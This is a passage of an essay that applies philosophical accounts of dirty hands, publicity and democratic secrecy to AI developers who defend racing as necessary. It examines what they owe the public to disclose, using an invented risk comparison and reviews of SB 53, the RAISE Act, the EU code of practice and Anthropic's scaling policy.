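If leaders act for citizens, the citizens may share their guilt. Hollis concluded, "When their hands get dirty, so do ours." In *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, Archard (2013) treats secrecy, authorisation and wrongdoing as separate questions to work out how far the public is complicit. As de Wijze describes his argument, citizens who authorise politicians to act for them get their hands dirty in the same way, but less so, because the politician is closer to the act, chooses it, and may choose badly. De Wijze is inclined to agree.

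The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that citizens never authorised dirty-handed acts. Hiring a debt collector doesn't authorise him to torture the debtor, even if nothing else would get your money back. Similarly, voters give politicians authority to govern within limits, and dirty-handed acts are often illegal or break the promises that won the election. Thompson claims that the leader acts with our consent and "not only in our name but on our principles", but the entry finds no argument for this, and citizens of a free country don't all have the same principles. Some will think the act should never have happened, while others will think it was right and not a wrong. Neither group has agreed to a justified wrong, though citizens who do think the leader should commit one share the guilt for it.

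De Wijze has argued elsewhere that every citizen, dissenters included, must help to make restitution, perhaps through higher taxes. The Stanford entry also says that dissenters may have a special duty to criticise what their leaders did and help repair the harm, but it separates this duty from guilt.

Dobel worries instead that shared guilt lets the leader off lightly. Elsewhere in the book, Thompson himself rejects the idea that responsibility disappears when it is spread over everyone. Leaders also help to create the consent they later rely on. Dobel's example is Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, who used his personal credibility to maintain support for escalating the Vietnam War. People who approve of a policy because they trust its advocate are less responsible for it than the advocate is. Victims also cannot count on the public to compensate them. A few officials shaped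 opinion in favour of interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and redress took more than forty years.

An executive who spends years persuading people that nobody can stop the AI race should hesitate to cite public acceptance of it. Customers who pay for a chatbot have authorised even less than voters have, and shareholders can accept the danger only for themselves.

### Leaders whom nobody elected

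An AI executive might reply that Thompson's demand concerns governments, not companies. Thompson argues that officials have special duties because they act for us, and holds them to stricter standards than people in private occupations. De Wijze's minimal conditions for democracy also concern politicians: citizens give them power by voting, the law applies equally to everyone, and politicians stay accountable and open about their plans. A company has to obey the law, but voters gave it no power, so perhaps it doesn't have to defend its business decisions to them.

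The baker, however, endangers nobody. A man who stores explosives in his cellar owes his neighbours an explanation, even if he holds no public office. Thompson says that a political decision without democratic legitimacy is an abuse of power and not a moral dilemma. Taken strictly, this would mean that a company that risks everyone's lives on its own authority can't even claim dirty hands. That reading is probably too strict, because Thompson is writing about public office and says only that similar problems occur in corporate roles, usually in milder form. But his argument does show that a mandate gives a leader some permission to take risks on other people's behalf, so an executive without one has more to justify.

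AI leaders therefore have a greater duty of public defence than elected leaders, though they can achieve less by fulfilling it. An elected leader who explains a secret act may win the voters' approval, but no existing body can approve a risk on behalf of everyone a frontier developer endangers. If the United States Congress voted to let American companies race, it would represent Americans at most, while people in Brazil and Nigeria would face the same danger without a vote. Walzer's prisoner was in a similar position because, as a rebel in a colony, he presumably had no say in choosing the politician who ordered his torture, and even unanimous consent from voters at home would not have included his.

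Developers can still address people outside their own country by publishing their reasons for anyone to examine and answering questions from foreign governments as well as their own. A treaty that set limits on the risk would come closer to consent, though some of the governments that signed it would not be accountable to their own people.

### Leaders who deny any wrong

Thompson's demand for a public defence still applies to leaders who deny having dirty hands and so see nothing to atone for. Cranston sincerely thought that he had done nothing improper, but Thompson believed that other people should also judge whether he had. If a sincere denial were enough, leaders with poor judgment could avoid explaining their conduct because they failed to see what was wrong with it.

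The leader may also deny responsibility on the ground that rivals would have built the same technology. Under Thompson's deliberately undemanding test of causal responsibility, which Dobel quotes, someone is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without what they did or failed to do. The necessity claim requires that a careful company changes the outcome for the better, and a company with that much influence could also change it for the worse. A leader who relies on that claim therefore can't also use Thompson's test to argue that the company made no difference because the danger would exist anyway.

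Ignorance is also a weak excuse. Thompson says that officials can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake, even if they did not foresee it, when they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. He mentions that strong incentives to finish a job as fast as possible increase the risk that people will compromise safety. Racing creates these incentives, and an executive who has publicly warned about the race can hardly claim not to know about them.

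Thompson's demand would be absurd if it applied to every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without explaining themselves, because legislatures have already settled who may drive and how fast. A frontier developer could similarly meet part of its duty by obeying rules that legislators wrote for the danger it creates. It would still have to defend its choices on anything the rules left open. For example, a law that requires a company to test its models does not settle how much risk of catastrophe the company may accept.

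## Hypothetical and actual publicity as tests of the decision to race

A developer that accepts Thompson's demand for a public defence still has to decide how much to tell the public. It can't publish everything, because some information would help thieves or people who want to build weapons. Philosophers have developed three standards for such cases. Hypothetical publicity requires that someone could openly state the principle behind an act, even if they never do. Actual publicity requires them to make the act or its reasons known to the people it affects. Second-order publicity lets them keep secrets but requires them to be open about the rules for what may stay secret.

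### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant set out the best-known form of hypothetical publicity in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. One of Kant's examples is a state that makes promises to its allies but intends to break them whenever its survival is at stake. If it announced this, other states would avoid alliances with it. Kant concludes that the maxim is wrong because the state has to hide it.

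According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), a maxim that fails the publicity test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong for another reason. A developer therefore can't show that racing is right just by announcing that it races.

Kant also applied the test to maxims, not to motives or particular acts. Suppose a founder wants to go down in history, and acts on the principle that careful people should build a dangerous technology before careless people do. The founder's vanity doesn't affect the result, because only the principle has to be compatible with publicity. A developer could likewise keep a particular training run secret and still pass the test.

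Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public. Real audiences include people who know little about AI and people who own shares in the company, so a poll on racing would give only a rough idea of what an ideal public would decide. Because the ideal public is imaginary, an executive can abuse the test by carrying it out alone and imagining reasonable listeners who agree with the decision to race.

### Sidgwick's secret morality

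The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do secretly "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". His reason was that people copy each other. A society needs a firm rule against lying, but a few well-chosen lies might do more good than harm. If the liars defended themselves in public, other people would lie when it did more harm than good, and the rule would weaken. Sidgwick saw that the same reasoning applied to his own doctrine, so utilitarians should also keep fairly quiet about their belief that secrecy can make an act right, though he published the argument himself.

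David Luban, an American legal philosopher, calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". Bernard Williams condemned it as "Government House utilitarianism", a phrase that evokes colonial governors who thought they knew best. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept his conclusion. The logic is hard to fault, because if only results matter and publicity changes the results, an act that would be wrong in the open can be right if it is done in secret.

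An executive could use this argument to justify keeping a high estimate of the risk private, reasoning that the public would otherwise force the most careful company to stop while the others carried on. But Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person could rarely be sure enough that a secret exception would do no harm. Social disapproval can't discourage bad acts that stay secret, and concealment damages a person's own habit of telling the truth. He also warned that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience and not for the good of the community.

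In discussing rebellion, Sidgwick comes surprisingly close to Walzer. He observed that most people think rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also think states should severely punish rebels who fail, since otherwise people would rebel without good cause. It may therefore be best for one person to do something and for everyone else to blame him for it. But Walzer would want the rebel himself to believe he did wrong, whereas Sidgwick's utilitarian only finds it useful that others believe it.

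### From imagined publicity to real disclosure

Luban argued in 1996 that the best way to get officials to form policies that *could* withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies *will* have to withstand it, which in practice means exposing them to some publicity. A minister who expects a memo to appear in the newspapers will write it more carefully than one who only imagines a critic. This applies especially to people who are confident of their own good intentions, because the critics they imagine are probably gentle.

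Luban distinguishes several levels of publicity. The lowest is general knowledge, which means that everyone knows something or can find it out. Anthropic's warning to investors about catastrophic risk is public in this sense, since anyone can look up the prospectus. Mutual knowledge requires people also to know that others know. If a chief executive gives the same warning at a televised hearing, legislators know that voters heard it, and voters know that legislators can't later claim they didn't know. The highest level is critical debate, in which people discuss what they know. Opponents of the company could then challenge its figures and suggest alternatives to racing.

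The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Kant meant critical debate. Hardly any maxim fails if it only has to be suitable for debate, and if it has to win an actual debate, the result depends on who is in the audience. Thompson still needs critical debate, the highest level of publicity, because people can hardly judge a warning they have no chance to question.

John Stuart Mill's argument against the secret ballot helps to settle who should hear a developer's reasons for racing. Mill thought voters had a duty to serve the public interest and should do so in public. He believed they also owed this openness to people who could not vote but had to live with the outcome, such as women in his time. People outside the United States are in a similar position with respect to American developers. But Mill admitted that openness also lets landlords and employers put pressure on voters,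 and Jeremy Bentham preferred the secret ballot for this reason. A developer that discloses its doubts to the public also discloses them to investors, who may push it to take more risk.

Kant's philosophy may support a duty of actual disclosure. Melissa Zinkin (2016) argues that it contains a moral duty not to keep our maxims secret. She rejects Christine Korsgaard's view that we may sometimes sidestep the moral law when facing evil, and argues that we should deal with evil in a non-ideal world through publicity. An executive who hides the company's reasoning because worse people are also building AI would be taking Korsgaard's side.

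### Self-defeat and unacceptability

A maxim can fail Kant's test because announcing it would stop it from working, or because the people it affects could not accept it. Kant treated these reasons as one, assuming that a plan must threaten everyone unjustly if it would provoke universal opposition once known.

The police regularly make plans that would fail if they announced them. If they published the date of a raid on the local mafia, its members would stay away that day. Yet few people would think the secret plan unjust, and the law-abiding neighbours would willingly accept it.

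The test can also make the opposite mistake, as in one of Kant's own examples, which the Stanford entry discusses under the name of secession. A large state wants to absorb a small one that breaks up its territory. Kant says it can't admit this, because small states would unite or other powers would intervene. But if the small state has no allies and nobody else cares, the large state can announce its plan and carry it out. The test therefore rules out the plan only when the aggressor is too weak to overcome resistance. Kant accepted something like this himself, remarking that a party with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal its plans.

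Luban suggests repairing the test by treating self-defeat as evidence of injustice only if whatever frustrates the plan rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Mafiosi who stay at home to avoid arrest have no such grounds, while small states that unite to keep their independence do. The repaired test gives the right answer in both cases, but only after we have judged whose resistance is justified, which is close to asking what the people affected could reasonably accept. It also gives no evidence of injustice when the plan targets a small state without allies, because nothing frustrates the plan.

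The result of the test also depends on how a plan is worded. "Raid the warehouse on Tuesday" defeats itself when published, but "surprise criminals when surprise is necessary" does not. Almost any plan can pass if its author describes it generally enough, and Kant gave no rule for how general a maxim should be. A developer could pass by saying that its principle is to benefit humanity. The test is informative only if the stated principle includes the danger and the rivals.

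### Testing the principle behind the race

A fair statement of the principle behind the necessity claim is "build what may cause catastrophe if you believe your rivals would be worse".

A developer that publishes its maxim of racing out of necessity can still carry it out. Anthropic has said something close to this in describing its "calculated bet", and investors still bought the shares. The nearest of Kant's examples is a state that attacks a powerful neighbour out of fear of what the neighbour might do. Kant thought that announcing this maxim would provoke the neighbour to strike first. Announcing a race might likewise make rivals hurry, but the developer could go on building. Much like the large state with a friendless neighbour, the developer passes this part of the test because nobody is in a position to stop it.

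It is harder to decide whether people exposed to the risk could accept the principle. In the invented example at the start of this report, a careful developer's entry lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 17.5%. A rational person who trusted these figures and could do nothing about the rivals would want the developer to join the race. This is a serious argument, and people can accept it without trusting the developer's motives, as long as they trust its arithmetic.

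But the principle as stated permits much more than this. It requires a developer to hold a belief about its rivals but not to have evidence for it, and few people would want to stake their lives on an executive's sincerity. It also sets no limit on risk, so if rivals would bring a 90% chance of catastrophe, a developer that would bring 89% may go ahead. And it doesn't require the developer to look first for another way to reduce the danger, such as an agreement among the companies. People at risk could reasonably insist on evidence, a limit on risk and a search for alternatives before they accepted any such principle.

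The principle has another problem when every developer applies it to its rivals. If each of five developers believes the other four would be more careless, at most one can be right, but the principle allows all five to build. A weaker version, under which a developer may build if it believes at least one rival would be more careless, is no better. Four of the five could then be right, and the most careless would probably be wrong and build too.

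Sincere beliefs can lead companies into a race that makes everyone less safe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if either of two companies builds alone and 20% if they race. Each company misjudges the other and thinks that leaving the field to it would mean a 30% chance. Both therefore prefer to race, and everyone faces twice the risk they would if only one company built. If both published their grounds for distrusting the other, an outsider could compare the two accounts and see that they can't both be right. An audience that exists only in an executive's imagination can't make that comparison.

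Sidgwick was the philosopher most willing to allow secret exceptions to moral rules, but his argument doesn't help developers here. He allowed some acts that would be disastrous if everyone did them, provided the agent had good reason to believe that few people would. His example was celibacy, which would end humanity if everyone chose it, but which individuals may choose because most people want children anyway. To use this defence, a developer would have to believe that most of its competitors would choose not to race, whereas the necessity claim assumes that they will race.

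The developer can reply that its rivals will build AI regardless of which principle it follows, so it needn't answer for what would happen if they all reasoned alike. That is a good reply if its decision has no effect on theirs. But the public is judging a practice as well as one company's decision, and may ask why each developer doesn't promise to stop if the others do. Kant's second formula, which fits this case, says that maxims that *need* publicity to succeed agree with both politics and right. "We will stop if our rivals verifiably stop" is such a maxim, because nobody can respond to a secret offer. The formula is too generous, since threats also need publicity to work. Still, a racing principle that the people at risk could accept would probably have to include such an offer, a ceiling on the risk, and an outside check on the developer's beliefs about its rivals.

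### Second-order publicity

The raid shows that even an acceptable principle may require some secrecy. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, argues that citizens can't evaluate some policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Mark Chinen, 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). He sees this as a conflict within democracy, because citizens need information to hold officials to account but may also want policies that work only in secret.

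Thompson proposes that secrecy be used only when necessary and that there be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". In undercover policing, for example, the officers' names are first-order secrets, while the law that permits the practice is public. The political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska suggests in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) that the necessity requirement may rest on an implicit appeal to hypothetical consent, because Thompson says citizens might well agree to such policies if they had the chance.

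Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) quotes an earlier and more exact version of the idea by Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann. In their version, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding its details. Citizens must be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified, and to review the details after officials have carried it out.

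Sidgwick would hide the rule about secrets as well as the secrets, but second-order publicity requires the rule to be public. American agencies come close to violating this requirement when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends such refusals if the public has debated the grounds for them and there are checks on the procedure. An agency that secretly invented new grounds for refusing would violate it.

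Arno Stirnimann, in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, adds that someone independent of the people hiding information should review each decision to hide it. These writers write mainly about governments. But Thompson's student Jonathan Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, argues that transparency duties bind "public and private actors alike", though he also defends some concealment.

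Necessity is a poor rule for deciding which secrets to allow. Gabriel Schoenfeld has defended the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project, arguing that self-preservation is a democracy's most fundamental business. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska replies that if necessity can override a principle once a threat is grave enough, officials can lower the threshold for each new threat. Her example is the British government's use of a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that important Cabinet minutes would always count as exceptional.

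Mokrosinska concludes that necessity can't authorise secrecy. At most, the community may look back and find no reason to regret it. She calls this vindication, a term she takes from David Owen, and compares it to dirty hands, because the act remains unjustified even though people are glad someone did it. On this view, a developer that hides something vital gambles on later opinion. It would do better to publish a list of the kinds of information it withholds, with reasons, before any crisis. An entry such as "whatever safety requires" would be inadequate because it excludes nothing.

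### What a developer may keep secret

Luban's correction to Kant's publicity principle suggests sorting a developer's secrets by who would use the information to frustrate the developer's plans, and whether they would have good grounds for doing so. The developer can publicly defend keeping a secret that only thieves and attackers would use this way, but not one that voters or regulators would use because they object to the danger.

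The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy of the model and try to remove its safeguards. A developer can say openly that it keeps dangerous weights secret and explain why, and people at risk have good reason to agree. The developer should also admit that secrecy protects its income, because a company that gave only the safety reason might keep using it to justify withholding the weights of old, harmless models.

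Security details, like the date of a raid, can justifiably be kept secret. Publishing a list of unrepaired weaknesses or the guards' routines would mainly help intruders. But the general standard of security should be public, because the necessity claim depends on it. If a careful developer builds a powerful model and then loses the weights to a reckless rival, it has strengthened the competitor it meant to keep behind. People can't judge the argument for racing unless they know whether the company expects its security to withstand an ordinary criminal, a foreign intelligence service, or neither.

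A release date is normally a commercial matter, but a forecast that the company's systems will reach some dangerous level of ability within a year tells legislators how long they have to act. If the developer fears that rivals would speed up after reading the forecast, that could justify delaying publication, or reporting confidentially to governments in the meantime, provided that the developer publishes the rule for the delay and its length. It could not justify keeping the forecast secret until the systems exist, because by then the forecast would no longer be useful.

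Secrecy is much harder to defend for risk estimates. If a company privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, publishing the figure might lead voters to demand a halt, with very good reason. The company may withhold the technical steps for misusing a model to make a weapon, but it can publish its estimate of the risk without describing them.

The best argument for hiding an estimate is that people would misunderstand it, because the figures are uncertain and newspapers may report a guess as a measurement. Luban's reasoning gives this some support, since a plan that fails only because the public prefers simple ideas is not necessarily unjust. But it doesn't follow that the company may keep quiet. Gutmann and Thompson, whom Chinen cites, hold that people who impose their will on others owe them reasons they can understand. A company can meet this standard by publishing a range and explaining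 how it was calculated. It should also disclose any wide disagreement among its staff.

Motives are the most awkward item. Kant's test does not cover them, executives are entitled to some privacy about their ambitions, and outsiders couldn't verify a confession of ambition. But a company's real purpose in racing is one of its reasons, and it may not hide that purpose behind a more attractive one. Luban imagines courts whose true purpose is to keep the peace, which they do best if people wrongly believe that the purpose is justice. Announcing the true purpose would defeat it. Similarly, a company that decided to race in order to win customers, but told the public that it was preventing catastrophe, would be relying on the public not knowing the truth. It would need to disclose the commercial purpose and the financial interests of the people who made the decision.

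The company should also make public its beliefs about its rivals, since its whole argument depends on them. Some of the evidence may come from people who would lose their jobs if the company named them. The company can withhold their names and still say which rivals it considers worse and in what respect.

### Secrets that citizens cannot see

This sorting works only if someone honest does it, and Sagar thinks citizens can't tell whether that has happened. To judge whether a secret is legitimate, they need to know what harm disclosing it would cause. They can't discuss that harm without learning the secret, so they leave the decision to the officials who hold it, which Sagar compares to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

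He thinks Gutmann and Thompson's criterion has the same weakness. It would require a government that wanted secret prisons to get public approval for the general policy, but would let it hide the details of each prison. The government can reply that even discussing the policy would do harm, and only the government can say whether this is true. If citizens insist, the government may give reasons too general to be useful. For decades, American officials refused to reveal even the total budget of the intelligence agencies, saying this would expose the agencies' sources and methods.

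A developer could easily do the same. Because it decides what counts as a security detail, it could classify an embarrassing risk estimate as one. It could also appeal to evidence that nobody else is allowed to see. Sagar gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, the American attorney general, who said that warrantless surveillance had helped to protect the country from terrorism but that he couldn't give examples because the programme was highly classified. Listeners would be equally unable to check an executive's claim that confidential information proves a rival's recklessness.

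Stirnimann's independent reviewer would help, but Sagar argues that reviewers only move the problem. If they also work in secret, citizens have to trust them without seeing the evidence. Reviewers also depend for access on the people they oversee. Most members of the Senate's intelligence committee, including Ron Wyden, learned about the warrantless surveillance from the press.

Reviewing the secret later, when disclosure is harmless, avoids some of these problems. But the people who hold the secret usually decide when it is safe to disclose. They can also destroy incriminating documents, as officials did in the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret American arms sales. Sagar adds, following Alexis de Tocqueville, that democracies often learn from their mistakes too late.

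Sagar is right that second-order publicity can't guarantee honest secrets, but it can make some kinds of dishonesty riskier. If a developer has publicly promised never to treat risk estimates as security details, an employee or reviewer who sees it do so can recognise a broken promise. Without the published rule, they would see only an ordinary decision to keep something confidential.

Citizens can also refuse to give weight to evidence they can't examine. Sagar rejects this as a general response to governments, because a society that authorises state secrecy has accepted that some information must stay hidden, and can't consistently ignore information merely because it is secret. Companies can't use this defence so easily. The law lets them protect trade secrets, but no public has authorised them to endanger people on the strength of evidence it isn't allowed to see. Chinen advises discounting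 a government's argument for secrecy heavily when its proponents can't answer hard questions, and this advice therefore applies to developers at least as strongly. A legislator who hears that a rival is reckless can ask for an independent person to examine the evidence, and can leave the claim out of the case for racing until that happens.

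## What an honest disclosure by a frontier developer would contain

A developer that pleads necessity is comparing two futures, one in which it races and one in which it stays out. People who want to check the comparison need to know what the developer expects in each, and how far they should trust its expectations. An honest disclosure would therefore have to cover six things:

1. which rivals are worse, in what way, and how close they are to building the same technology;
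2. how likely catastrophe is if the company races, counting the danger from its rivals as well as from its own models;
3. how likely catastrophe is if the company abstains;
4. what its leaders want from the race, including money and power;
5. which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them;
6. what would make the company stop.

The company has to say how close each rival is, as well as how reckless, because a reckless rival matters little if it is five years behind. It also has to disclose its leaders' motives, because nobody can measure these probabilities, and outsiders have to rely on the judgment of people who may become much richer if they decide to race. Any desire for power is also relevant because, if the company wins, its leaders will control the technology, and what they would do with it is part of the danger.

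Racing can be better than abstaining without being necessary, because the developer might have had other options, such as staying slightly behind the frontier or offering its rivals a joint slowdown. It can claim necessity only if it considered such options and found them worse. Necessity can also end. Walzer could say roughly when Britain's emergency was over, and a developer should be able to say in advance what would end its own.

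### A worked comparison

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company abstains and leaves the field to a rival. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the company races, it builds powerful AI first half the time, and the chance of catastrophe is then 10%. The rival gets there first the other half of the time, but it has hurried to keep up and now brings a 25% chance. The total risk of racing is

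0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%.

This is less than 20%, so the necessity claim holds. But if the hurry raises the rival's risk to 32%, the total is 21% and the claim fails.

| | Risk if the company leads | Risk if the rival leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company abstains | – | 20% | 20% |
| Company races, rival hurries a little | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Company races, rival hurries a lot | 10% | 32% | 21% |

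The company's models are equally safe in both racing cases and it wins equally often, but the answer changes because a competitor takes more safety risks under pressure. With these figures, racing helps only if the rival's risk stays below 30%, though that limit depends on the company's odds of winning. For racing to reduce the total risk, the company has to win more than a third of the time if the rival's risk is 25%, and about 55% of the time if it is 32%.

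A company could truthfully publish any one of these figures without justifying anything. The 10% compares well with the rival's 20%, but it omits the half of cases in which the rival wins. The 17.5% is favorable only when compared with the 20%. Readers who see both totals also need to know that the 17.5% depends on a guess about the rival's haste, because that guess could easily be wrong.

The table also compares only racing and abstaining. If the rival would agree to a joint slowdown that cut the risk to 12%, racing at a 17.5% risk would be the wrong choice even though it is better than abstaining.

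### What American law requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on frontier AI in 2024. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. A State Assembly analysis described it as a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency.

Most of the duties in SB 53 fall on large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and secure the weights of unreleased models. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may put this summary in a system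 card, a document developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

These duties cover only part of what people need to know about the risk if the company races. The company has to assess the danger from its own models, but not how its entry into the race affects the danger from other developers' models. The legal threshold for catastrophic risk is also fairly low, at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so a company could apparently comply without distinguishing a bad accident from human extinction.

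The framework comes closest to a stopping condition, since developers must describe how they review the risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But they don't have to name a level of risk at which they would refuse. They also don't have to disclose anything about their rivals, the risk if they abstained, their motives or the alternatives they rejected.

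SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, or about how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule doesn't seem to cover false claims that a rival is reckless, although the necessity claim depends on claims of that kind. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception should reduce this worry, and a company can't stay silent where it owes the public a summary. But it can stay silent about most of the six items, and a cautious lawyer may well advise it to.

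The rules on secrecy are closer to what Thompson wants. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company does not have to publish a report on a model until it releases the model, after it has decided to race and completed the training.

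New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawmakers replaced much of its original text with language similar to California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026), but the amended bill is somewhat stricter in places (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each matter in their framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

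New York also requires large developers to file a list of their owners, which is the closest either state comes to requiring disclosure of financial interests. A privately held company has to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a listed company only has to name holders of 50% or more. A founder who owns less than half of a listed company could therefore gain an enormous sum from the race without appearing on the list.

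### What European regulators see

European regulators receive more information from developers than the American public does. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each serious harm. They must also explain their criteria for accepting risks and use them to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using a model. This requirement is much closer to a stopping condition than anything in the American laws, although each company writes its own criteria.

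Signatories must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger, which would help legislators judge how much time they have. Signatories may study competitors' models when gathering information about a risk, but the code doesn't require them to work out what would happen if they left the race.

Most of this goes to the AI Office, the European regulator. Signatories send it their unredacted frameworks and reports on their models, which a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* describes as "basically system cards". They publish summaries only when needed to deal with the risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. European officials may therefore be able to question a company's reasons for accepting a risk, but voters in Europe and elsewhere may never see those reasons.

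Companies could publish more than the law requires, but the available evidence suggests that many don't. CalMatters (2025) reported that a Stanford University group studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents. The companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year. Rishi Bommasani, a member of the group, expected SB 53 to bring much-needed disclosure, so later scores may be better. But a company could promptly report every incident without explaining why it races.

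### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block dangerous releases. It would also make developers publish regular reports on their overall level of risk, which California and New York don't require. Anthropic had committed itself to such reports a few months earlier, in version 3.0 of its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, which took effect in February 2026.

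Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic promises to assess the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it and why.

Anthropic has to disclose more if it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and defends its own work partly by pointing to other developers. It must then say what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how this affected its decision. It must also discuss the benefits of advancing the frontier and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

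This covers more of the six items than either American law does. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Neither American law requires this acknowledgment. An executive who makes it admits the danger while pleading necessity.

The policy is weakest on how the company's own conduct affects its rivals. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for arguing that its systems pose relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the worked example, the rival poses a 20% risk if the company abstains and as much as 32% if it races, so only the 20% is unavoidable. If the company took the 32% as given, it would compare this with its own 10% and decide to race, even though its racing had increased the rival's risk. Anthropic could correct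 for this in a Risk Report by estimating how much its releases speed up its competitors, but the policy doesn't specifically require this.

Other items are missing or incomplete. Anthropic promises to discuss its mission where relevant, but not its revenue or its founders' shares. It has to report its efforts to get regulation, but not any other alternatives it considered and rejected. It may also redact "confidential business information", which could include much of what it knows about its competitors.

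### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have a simpler stopping condition. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

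Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

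This is the necessity claim again, and the old pledge never fit it well. Suppose the company in the worked example had promised to stop if its own models carried a risk above 5%. Their risk is 10%, so it would have to stop, which would raise the total risk from 17.5% to 20%. A company that believed the necessity claim would therefore expect that keeping its promise could make everyone less safe. Anthropic could have seen this when it made the pledge in September 2023, since it already had competitors.

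In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. For instance, a researcher might have joined the company because of the pledge, or a legislator might have thought regulation was less urgent. The research organisation GovAI gives the change a qualified defence in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On balance, GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow, but whether the change does good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Those reactions could matter a good deal, because eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first.

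GovAI gives a good reason for Anthropic to withdraw a promise it no longer expects to keep. But Mowshowitz's objection remains, because someone who breaks a promise for a good reason still owes something to the people who relied on it. At the least, Anthropic should tell them when its leaders first doubted they would keep the promise and what changed their minds.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields. If it has a clear lead in building such AI, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If all its close competitors can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remains free to pause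 whenever it thinks fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation the necessity claim describes. A single careless competitor can release Anthropic from the promise to match the others. In such a race, the policy sets no level of risk at which the company would have to stop. This may follow from the company's reasoning, since the necessity claim sets no limit on risk either. If Anthropic accepts that conclusion, it should say so plainly, because the people at risk may not accept it.

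### Whether the estimates are too uncertain to publish

A developer may reply that it would publish the comparison if it knew the numbers. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases, and informed people disagree widely about how large it is.

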